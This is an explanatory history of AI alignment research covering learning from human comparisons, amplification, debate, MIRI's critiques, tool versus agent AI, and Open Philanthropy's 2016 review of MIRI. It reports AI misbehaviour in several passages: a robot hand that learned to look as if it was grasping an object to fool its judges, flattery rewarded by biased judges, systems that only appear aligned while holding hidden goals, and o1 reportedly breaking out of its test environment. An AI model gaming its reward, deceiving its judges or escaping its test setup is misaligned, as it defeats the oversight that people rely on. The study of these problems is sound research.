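Christiano also narrowed the meaning of "alignment", a word he had adopted in 2017 after an email discussion in which MIRI's staff objected to "control". In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Learning of that preference would make it a better assistant but would not make it more aligned.

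Much of what other researchers had called alignment falls outside this definition. The designers don't have to work out what is good for people, as Yudkowsky had tried to do with coherent extrapolated volition, because an aligned AI would try to find that out itself, though it might get it wrong. Christiano thought such questions were much less urgent and probably needed different techniques. He also left out ways of containing a machine with other goals, such as locking it in a secure box.

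Critics doubted that a machine's motives can be cleanly separated from its mistakes. If a robot wrongly infers that an addict wants his drug and fetches it for him, it may be trying to do what he wants or pursuing a different goal, and the definition gives no test to tell which. Others worried that machines trying to help could still damage people's judgement, for example by offering them things as hard to resist as a video game. They thought this problem was also urgent, and that using "alignment" only for the problem of motives made it seem less so.

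Christiano admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise. In particular, a system's motive may differ from the score its designers trained it to maximise. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but people generally don't try to have as many descendants as possible. In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (December 2018), Carroll found no generally accepted definition, though Christiano's had gained "a decent amount of traction".

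### Learning from comparisons

Training a system to do what people want requires a signal of whether it has succeeded. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good backflip, and a person can't demonstrate one with a one-legged robot's body, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and choose the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) derived a reward signal from such choices.

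They trained a neural network, the *reward model*, to give a number to each moment of behaviour. Adding up the numbers over a short video clip gives the clip's total reward, r. For two clips A and B, the model predicts a person's choice by the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A's total is 2 higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88 per cent, and if A's total is 4 higher, it is about 98 per cent. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning.

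The designers don't know the right totals in advance, so they adjust the network to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each choice is −log P, where P is the probability that the network gave it. When A is ahead by 2, the penalty is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B, so a surprising choice changes the network much more than an expected one. Christiano and his co-authors also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which reduces the probability of picking A from 88 per cent to about 84. Without this allowance, one careless click on an obvious pair could badly distort the reward.

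Training then runs as a loop:

1. The system acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The computer selects pairs of clips from the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them.
3. The reward model is updated to fit all the choices so far, which changes the reward that the system is trying to earn.

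All three steps run at the same time. To save the person's time, the researchers trained several reward models and asked mostly about pairs on which the models' predictions differed. This was only a rough guide to which questions would be informative, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a score, but hid the score from the system and used it to measure what the system had learned. On eight simulated robot tasks, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the real score after 700 comparisons. The team used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, and the results were more mixed. Contractors, who had only a one- or two-sentence description of the task, usually made each comparison in three to five seconds, so no task took more than about five hours of human time. The researchers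 estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 for labour at the American minimum wage and $25 for computing.

In the driving game Enduro, training on people's choices produced a better player than training on the game's own score. An untrained player rarely passes another car by chance, so it rarely scores, but the contractors who made the choices gave it credit for getting closer to passing one.

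The researchers then trained behaviours that had no score. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800, and a driver in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300. These results show the method's purpose better than the scored tasks do, but they are a weaker measure of its performance because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results from videos.

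The method also failed in several ways. In the game Q*bert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because such short clips are confusing to watch. In Breakout and Space Invaders it improved but did not match ordinary reinforcement learning, even when a computer supplied perfectly consistent choices. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the goal, so people had to keep judging the system as its behaviour changed.

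OpenAI described a more worrying failure when it announced the experiments. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to the judges to be grasping it.

### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI used human feedback to fine-tune its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and to train models to summarize text in 2020. In January 2022 it introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better because it was trained on sample answers written by people and on their rankings of the model's own answers. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November. Human feedback soon became a routine part of training commercial language models. The main change from the 2017 work was that people compared written answers instead of video clips.

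The main limit also carried over, because the reward depends on what the judges prefer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, note that people often choose flattering or persuasive answers over truthful ones, and may favour answers that are longer or agree with them. Training can magnify a small bias. Suppose judges choose a flattering wrong answer over a plain correct one 60 per cent of the time. The formula then gives the flattering answer a reward about 0.4 higher. A system that maximises reward will choose the flattering answer every time, not just 60 per cent of the time.

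Developers can replace some human judgement with automatic checks, such as running tests on a program. But Liu and colleagues point out that an incomplete check may accept work that doesn't do what the user asked.

### Amplification

Even honest and careful judges can't quickly compare two economic policies or two plans for protecting a large computer network. They could wait to see the results, but a system that gets one judgement every ten years learns very slowly. Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI published two proposals for solving this problem in 2018, well before language models made it a practical one.

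In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the same answer on its own. The person can then use the improved model to answer a harder question, and the process repeats.

Suppose eight people change seats by a fixed rule. Whoever is in seat 1 moves to seat 4, and the rule also sends seat 4 to seat 2, seat 2 to seat 7, and seat 7 to seat 5. The supervisor wants to know where the person in seat 1 will be after four moves, but can follow only two moves. The model first learns to copy the supervisor's two-move answers. The supervisor then asks it where two moves lead from seat 1 and gets seat 2, then asks where two moves lead from seat 2 and gets seat 5. The model learns to answer four-move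 questions directly, so the supervisor can then find where eight moves lead by asking two of them.

Christiano and colleagues tested a version of this puzzle with 64 positions and up to 63 moves, along with four others, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one they trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. They gave it only 7,000 examples of how to divide up the moving puzzle. Ordinary training on the five puzzles took tens of millions of correct answers, which no human expert could supply.

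But a short program divided the questions in place of a person, so the experiments didn't show whether people can divide up real questions. To compare two designs for a public transport system, for instance, a supervisor could ask copies of the model about cost, capacity, reliability and who would be badly served. Someone still has to decide how much each answer matters, and the result will leave out any consideration that nobody asks about. The researchers replied that the division doesn't have to be efficient or complete, as long as it produces a slightly better answer than one copy of the model would give.

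Mistakes can also build up. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time for two moves and every mistake carries through, it will be right 98 per cent of the time for four moves but only 72 per cent for 64. The researchers saw accuracy fall slightly at each level, but not enough to stop the model from learning. In a real case, a supervisor would have no list of correct answers for detecting this loss.

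### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't known either of these things, but can settle the question by checking one fact, how long the express service takes. The debate leaves out beaches, prices and every other destination, because a system that knew a better argument would have used it.

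A mathematical example shows how much work this could save the judge. Suppose one system claims there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test a million, so the system must split its claim into 41,538 primes below 500,000 and 36,960 above. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and the opponent identifies a false one. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after at most twenty divisions they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

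Two perfect debaters could lead a judge with limited time to the right answer on a very large class of problems called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in games like Go. With only one debater, the same judge can settle only questions that have a short, checkable proof. Irving and colleagues called these results analogies because no real system argues perfectly and people are not algorithms.

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the researchers said only experiments could settle. In their first experiment, two programs argued about which digit was in a picture by revealing single pixels to a third program that acted as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The programs could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, and because the judge was a program, the experiment didn't test whether a person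 could resist a persuasive speech.

Liu and colleagues tested the human part. They had language models argue over who committed the crime in four short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, for example by adding technical jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the changes shifted decisions towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

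This is good evidence that the style of an argument can mislead judges, but it doesn't measure how well debate as a whole would work. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the fallacy or explain the jargon, which a debater would learn to do. On the other hand, systems trained to win thousands of debates might find much better tricks than these.

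Debate also has a problem that better judges wouldn't solve. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, which have so many steps that an honest debater can't find the mistake, even knowing there is one. In the example of the primes, the opponent might know the total is wrong without knowing which half to challenge. Researchers still pursue the idea, however. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses it as the basis for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

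### Why the work moved into laboratories

Researchers could study Löb's theorem or balance a simulated pole with at most an ordinary computer, but to test whether human feedback still worked on the most capable models, they needed access to those models, which only a few companies could afford to build. Researchers who found a better way to supervise a system also had to persuade the people training it to use the method. Irving and his co-authors wanted safe methods to produce systems about as strong as unsafe ones, because a laboratory under pressure from competitors might otherwise not adopt the safe methods.

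Christiano's view therefore made it urgent for safety researchers to work inside the laboratories. When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in 2016, Amodei was at Google Brain and Christiano was at Berkeley. A year later both were at OpenAI, where they worked on the comparison experiments with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Irving was also at OpenAI when he and his colleagues proposed debate. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) introduction to an interview with him.

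DeepMind's researchers set out a similar programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", and proposed learning a reward from the user's feedback and training the agent to maximise it. For tasks that the user couldn't judge alone, other agents trained in the same way would help the user evaluate the results. By the end of 2018 the two laboratories were working on much the same problem of how people can supervise a system that does things they can't easily check.

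These teams had a commercial reason to exist as well as a safety one. In their paper on amplification, Christiano and his co-authors gave two reasons for wanting better training signals. The first was that machines could then do new kinds of work. A company that wanted a more useful chatbot would have paid for some of this research even if nobody there had worried about superintelligence.

### Systems that only look aligned

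MIRI's researchers doubted that better supervision would be enough. Suppose one model gives good answers because it is trying to help, while another has a different goal and gives the same answers because it has worked out what its judges approve of. Both models get the same reward in training, but the second may behave differently once nobody is judging it, or once it no longer needs approval. In 2018 Yudkowsky argued that designers can use a training score to punish a system for failing to do what they want, but can't easily use it to ensure that the system does only that.

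Yudkowsky also expected the engineering to go badly. He thought Christiano's plan would work only if researchers could fix any problems in training a system to reproduce human thinking within about six months. He pointed to generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that learn by competing with each other, which had stayed unstable for much longer.

Christiano agreed that a system might behave well in training for the wrong reasons. He suggested having a separate team, or another AI, search for situations where the system would behave badly, and then training the system on those. He also hoped that people with help from amplified models could examine the system's inner workings. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version where a person and the current model inspect the model again each time its training target changes. Christiano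 said that his ideas for making systems reliable were further from working than his ideas for learning a reward.

MIRI also made the broader claim that nobody could align prosaic AI. He argued that proving this would require ruling out every possible method, much as proving that a computer system is secure requires ruling out every possible attack. He thought nobody had come close, but that a proof would be extremely valuable, because people would know that they couldn't catch up on alignment after building the AI and would have to agree not to build it.

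This is a good argument for doing the research, but it gives no reason to expect it to succeed. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to the proposed inspections. The person relies on copies of the model to understand what the model is doing, and if the model has a hidden goal, its copies probably share it.

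## The view that the problem was wrongly posed

Some critics thought alignment researchers had started from false assumptions about AI. Holden Karnofsky and Eric Drexler doubted that advanced AI had to be an agent with a goal of its own. Andrew Ng thought nobody could usefully work on the problem yet. Others objected that companies and governments were already doing harm with ordinary systems, and that research on machines' goals would not address most of that harm.

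### A map program has no plans for the driver

People had repeatedly asked the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess SIAI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. He expected SIAI's work to have no effect, and thought any effect it did have would make a disaster more likely.

Karnofsky imagined that SIAI had finished its theory, built a superintelligence, and asked a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the proof that its goal was Friendly. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still find that a security proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky thought complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them.

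He also thought SIAI had overlooked a safer design, in which software works like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. For example, it might display a 40-minute route, and a driver who wants to stop at a bakery could take a 45-minute one instead. The program isn't designed to bring about any particular journey, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

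Karnofsky called such a program a *tool*. Both a tool and an *agent* use the available data to calculate which action would maximize some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky expected that they could run a general AI as a tool too. People could then ask it to help design a safe agent, which might make all earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary.

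Some people had told him that someone would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to skip ordinary testing would be unlikely to apply SIAI's theory either.

Yudkowsky responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, with help from Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman. He argued that a planning tool needs most of the same parts as an agent. The tool has to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of each plan, search through far more plans than it can check one by one, and explain its choice. A team building such a tool would therefore need the same specialists that SIAI wanted to train.

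Explaining a plan can be as difficult as making it. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. The tool must therefore select what to tell people, and its designers must decide what counts as a good explanation. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair. His death ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. If the designers score the tool on how good the outcome is, rather than on accuracy, it may score higher by telling the patient something false.

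In the comments, Karnofsky proposed that a program calculate the best plan according to AIXI and print it by a fixed method, without scoring explanations and with no code for carrying out the plan. People would question the program about the plan's effects, change the goal if the plan looked destructive, and act on the plan only when it seemed safe. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to give AIXI a goal about the outside world. Soares later illustrated this difficulty with the example of diamonds, where AIXI's plan might be to put a picture of diamonds in front of the camera.

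Someone reading the printed plan might notice the picture, though, and Karnofsky wanted plans printed for that reason. His procedure works only if people can understand a plan that is better than any they could have devised themselves, and he gave little reason to think they could.

Other critics doubted that a tool AI would remain a tool. *Tools want to become agents*, a post from July 2014, considers a tool that has to find the best plan using its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be for the owner to run it as an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that systems which act and learn for themselves would be more intelligent and more valuable than tools. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent.

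### What SIAI conceded

Karnofsky also doubted that SIAI was competent. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of its annual budget. He thought its staff claimed special insight into rational thinking without achievements to support the claim, and spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund for that cause and wait for a better organisation. Some of SIAI's supporters had told him that the stakes justified a gift even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky did too.

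Muehlhauser had read a draft, and his comment appears at the top of the published post. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in SIAI's writing. He put the argument about tools in the second group. In the discussion under his longer response, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he said SIAI was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit its books. SIAI's board had reported the theft even though it expected to lose donations by doing so. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never claimed to be good at managing people.

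Karnofsky (2016) later changed his mind about the cause. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he recalled assuming that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. After getting to know researchers in the field, he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he stopped treating the experts' silence as evidence of safety. He had also become more hopeful about projects that people can't improve by repeated trial and error. He did not say that Yudkowsky had refuted the idea of tool AI.

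### Services instead of a mind

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. Together, these services could do anything a superintelligence could do, without any single system needing to be a general agent. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), largely in response to discussions with safety researchers.

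Drexler first applied this to Good's intelligence explosion. AI research consists of tasks that people do, such as designing chips, improving training methods and testing the results. If AI gradually automates human work, it will automate these tasks too, and each improvement will speed up the next. Progress could therefore become extremely fast without any program rewriting itself. He thought a self-modifying agent would be harder to build than the separate services and would add nothing useful to them.

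He also thought people confused learning with competence. A brilliant scientist who lost the ability to form new memories would still be brilliant. Developers can likewise train a system, stop the training, test the fixed version at length, and release it without the training machinery.

Drexler's main example was translation. A superintelligent translator might know a great deal of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task ends when it finishes the text. Trying to acquire more computers or avoid being switched off would only slow the translation down. Drexler supported this with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, arguing that if any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a very high level can be combined with a small goal that takes a minute to complete.

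Drexler also addressed Yudkowsky's worry that an adviser might manipulate people. Suppose treatment A cures 90 per cent of the patients who take it, but only 30 per cent would agree to take it. Treatment B cures 50 per cent, and 80 per cent would agree. If offered to 100 patients, A would cure 27 and B would cure 40. An adviser rewarded for each cure gains by frightening patients into taking A. If its designers instead score each treatment by its results among the people who take it, A gets 90 and B gets 50 however many agree, so the adviser gains nothing by frightening anyone. Drexler admitted that competition might still favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

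He accepted that people could use services to commit crimes, fight wars or build dangerous agents, and that some of these risks might arrive sooner than expected. He also thought research on agents was still useful, for example to find out when a group of ordinary services might begin to behave like an agent. But he expected little demand for the most dangerous kind of agent, and he thought leaders would have little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines, because such decisions are important and usually leave time for people to evaluate advice.

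In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, a researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. One difficulty is that anyone who can buy all the services can also connect them. If one service plans, another writes software and a third sends messages, a short program that passes each one's output to the next may make the combination behave much like the kind of agent Drexler thought would be unnecessary.

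### The same model as tool and agent

By 2026 AI companies were selling agents that write and run software, browse the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, says that laboratories make their systems act more like agents because users want this and it makes business sense. It also mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

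Karnofsky was right that developers can separate calculation from action. A language model that suggests a command is a tool, and the same model becomes an agent when a program around it runs the command. Many coding agents ask permission before each step, but users tire of the questions and turn them off. Karnofsky had allowed for people giving a tool more autonomy once experience showed that it was working. But he expected the tool to remain the normal form of AI, and commercial pressure worked against that. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2012 that most software already acts without asking. A car applies its stability control, and a trading program places orders in microseconds, because waiting for a person would do more harm than the person's advice would do good.

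Some parts of Drexler's description have held up better than others. Developers still train a model and then release a version of it, and an agent that books flights or repairs software is the kind of bounded service he had in mind. But *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reassessment written more than four years after the report, objects that he neglected *foundation models*, which developers train on very broad data and adapt to many tasks. His report had suggested a separate model for each task in the economy. One reader of the reassessment went further and saw a trend towards a single system that acts as a whole. A company can still limit what a foundation model does in each product, but the model no longer lacks the ability to do other tasks.

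### Overpopulation on Mars

Karnofsky also thought that SIAI was working too early. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported SIAI, suggested research on tripwires that would shut down an AI when it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted that their value was hard to judge because nobody knew when the systems that might need them would arrive. Karnofsky said that this was exactly his issue. He also compared some of SIAI's work to designing Facebook before anyone had used the Internet or even built a computer. He thought better AI tools might change the world so much that the theory became useless, or programmers might find that making a system more intelligent already meant making it more helpful.

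Many machine-learning researchers had a similar view. Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought evil AI might be a serious problem one day, but he saw no way to work on it productively yet. He thought the public should discuss the effect of machines on jobs instead.

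The following year Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in ten to twenty-five years, 67.5 per cent expected it after more than twenty-five years, and 25 per cent said never. He took this as evidence that the experts didn't consider it a threat. But the survey had asked only about dates, and Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that someone can expect superintelligence in thirty years and still be worried about it.

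The usual reply to Ng was that the theory might take decades. If superintelligence is fifty years away and alignment takes forty years to solve, researchers can wait only ten. In *Human Compatible*, Russell compared AI research to a plan for moving humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. In his exchange with Karnofsky's supporters and critics, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that a sufficiently competent civilisation would have started the mathematics before it had the machines. He agreed that a century earlier it would have been very hard to see what the problem looked like, because nobody had computers, Gödel's theorems or decision theory.

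This reply works better against Brooks than against Ng. Brooks thought the danger was too far away, but if the research will take a long time, that is a good reason to start early even if the danger is distant. Ng thought early work would achieve nothing, and if he was right, starting sooner would only waste more effort. Christiano's experiments with human feedback are some evidence against Ng, since OpenAI was using the method in a commercial language model within five years. But the experiments began with learning systems that already existed, so they are little evidence of whether anyone could have made useful progress in 2001.

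Some prominent researchers have changed their minds about the timing. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought AI more intelligent than people was thirty to fifty years away or more, and no longer did. Yoshua Bengio shortened his estimate that year to between five and twenty years. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting in the world, a design close to Karnofsky's tool. They proposed it because they considered agents dangerous and saw companies racing to build them, whereas Karnofsky had expected tools to be the default.

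Ng did not change his mind, and in 2023 he said he couldn't see how AI posed any meaningful risk of human extinction. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, who had signed the same 2015 open letter as Hinton and Bengio, compared such fears to demanding in 1925 that engineers urgently work out how to control airliners crossing oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that engineers made airliners safe over decades by building and improving them. But those engineers could study a crash and then build a better aeroplane, and Yudkowsky and Soares thought a superintelligence might not leave people that chance.

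### Whose intentions, and whose harm

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" judged accidents by what a system's designer had intended. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited", written for a 2020 workshop, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared this approach with real accidents. They found that the earlier paper's vocabulary described some of what went wrong, but that explaining why systems and their safety measures fail also requires a sociotechnical account, one that includes the people and institutions around the machine.

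The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows the difference. An Uber self-driving test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. American accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Amodei and colleagues could describe this as distributional shift. But Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator was looking at her phone. Either better image recognition or a second operator might have saved Herzberg. The investigators criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight as well as the operator.

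The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, made the political version of this argument in "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, 2023). They observed that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought a purely technical programme was inadequate even for the more extreme dangers, because it left out the incentives of the people building the systems. They also argued that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values an AI should follow.

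In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini proposed defining AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By this definition, work on bias, misinformation and privacy belongs to the field as much as work on superintelligence does. They objected to safety researchers' habits of defining the field by future catastrophes and treating it as a branch of safety engineering. They wanted people to judge each project by its merits instead.

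None of these critics published a rival budget, but one based on their arguments would probably have paid for accident investigators, independent auditors, social scientists and lawyers, and for ways to give the people affected by a system some say in its use. A funder who agreed with Raji and Dobbe could have found plenty of this work to support in 2016, without waiting for more capable machines.

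Alignment researchers can answer that good institutions still need methods that work. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue an acceptable goal, a regulator can forbid building one but can't make it safe. Judging problems on their merits doesn't settle the priorities either. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 per cent will count about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, more than almost any present harm, while someone who thinks the figure is meaningless will leave it out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition places both people in one field, but they would still fund different work.

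The two sides agree on more than their disputes over the word "safety" suggest. Russell's machine with a fixed objective and a company pursuing profit can both increase a number while damaging something it leaves out. In 2015, Soares himself named policy and international coordination as the most neglected part of the problem. Researchers on both sides also have reason to want outsiders to inspect powerful systems, since a company that profits from a system is a poor judge of its safety. Lazar and Nelson would let those outsiders ask whether the company should build the system at all, and an alignment researcher who thinks the problem is unsolved has good reason to ask the same question.

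## Was missing theory the main obstacle?

MIRI's founders predicted that people who built a very capable AI without understanding how it reasons would probably be unable to make it safe. Their critics predicted that MIRI's theory, even if finished, would not apply to the AI that people actually built. Both predictions could turn out to be true.

Soares compared the mistakes he feared to a decision by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning, and the choice was still a major source of security holes decades later. He thought serious flaws in an advanced AI usually wouldn't cause a catastrophe, because they would stop it from working or make it misbehave so obviously that nobody would release it. He worried instead about a careful team that could see its system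 wasn't aligned but couldn't work out how to fix it in a reasonable time.

### The review of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, and the grant would have paid for four to six more researchers. To decide, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best results from the previous eighteen months.

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers, all on highly reliable agent design. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a system can reason about itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute, and because Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped to write older papers.

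The technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, each with his own research programme. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed the papers as external reviewers. The fifth result, on what MIRI called logical induction, was still unwritten and confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for risks from AI, reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

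Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. Its advisers compared the five results to what an intelligent unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". Some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable if someone pursued it well.

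The comparison with a student covers only five results, chosen partly because their authors were new. It also measures how much the researchers had produced, which is weak evidence of whether the problems were worth solving.

One paper did impress its outside reviewer. In it, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar gave HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a limited way to accept a statement by proving that a proof of it exists. Löb's theorem blocks this step in general. The reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this, but noted that they had not tried the method on a program that updates itself. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed, and said that Kumar's follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed more development.

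### What MIRI expected the reviewers to say

Before the reviews, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions. He gave a paper on "inductive coherence" a 60 per cent chance of being judged middling by an outside reviewer, 20 per cent good and 20 per cent bad. He gave the HOL paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good outside review. He was right about the general reception, but less accurate about the details. He had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one found enough problems in the proofs of another paper that they could not confirm its main result. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

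Yudkowsky explained in advance why good work might not impress anyone. He thought a technique usable in a real AI would have a simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, that would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem. In his view, complicated proofs showed where MIRI was still confused. The greatest benefit came from stating a problem clearly enough for others to see that it was unsolved.

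If Yudkowsky was right, reviewers would have been unimpressed whether MIRI was succeeding or failing, so their verdict is weak evidence. But a funder would then have had almost no way to tell whether MIRI was succeeding. Open Philanthropy recorded MIRI's prediction and said it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, other than the long conversations it was already having.

The advisers also had a different idea of what good research looks like. One cited Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method that tends to overestimate how well things will go. Suppose a program has two actions, both worth 0, and its estimate of each is independently equally likely to be +1 or −1. It takes the higher estimate, which is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise. On average, that estimate is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, although the true value is 0. A later version, double Q-learning, picks the action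 with one set of estimates and scores it with another, which removes the error in this example. The adviser wanted more work like this, on whether a particular system is behaving reasonably.

Soares thought such work was valuable but expected machine-learning researchers to do it anyway. He also accepted that the first AI systems more intelligent than people would probably be ones that nobody understood in a principled way. He attributed his disagreement with the advisers to being more pessimistic about aligning such systems and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

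Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, and thought it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It had strong reservations about the research, but doubted its judgement because MIRI had worked on the problem for years when hardly anyone else did, and few people were qualified to assess the results. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on alignment and to compensate its staff for the time spent on the review.

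### Dewey's estimate

Dewey explained his view in more detail in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and the standard decision theories were unsatisfactory, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of how it worked that gave them confidence in it, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would supply such a description.

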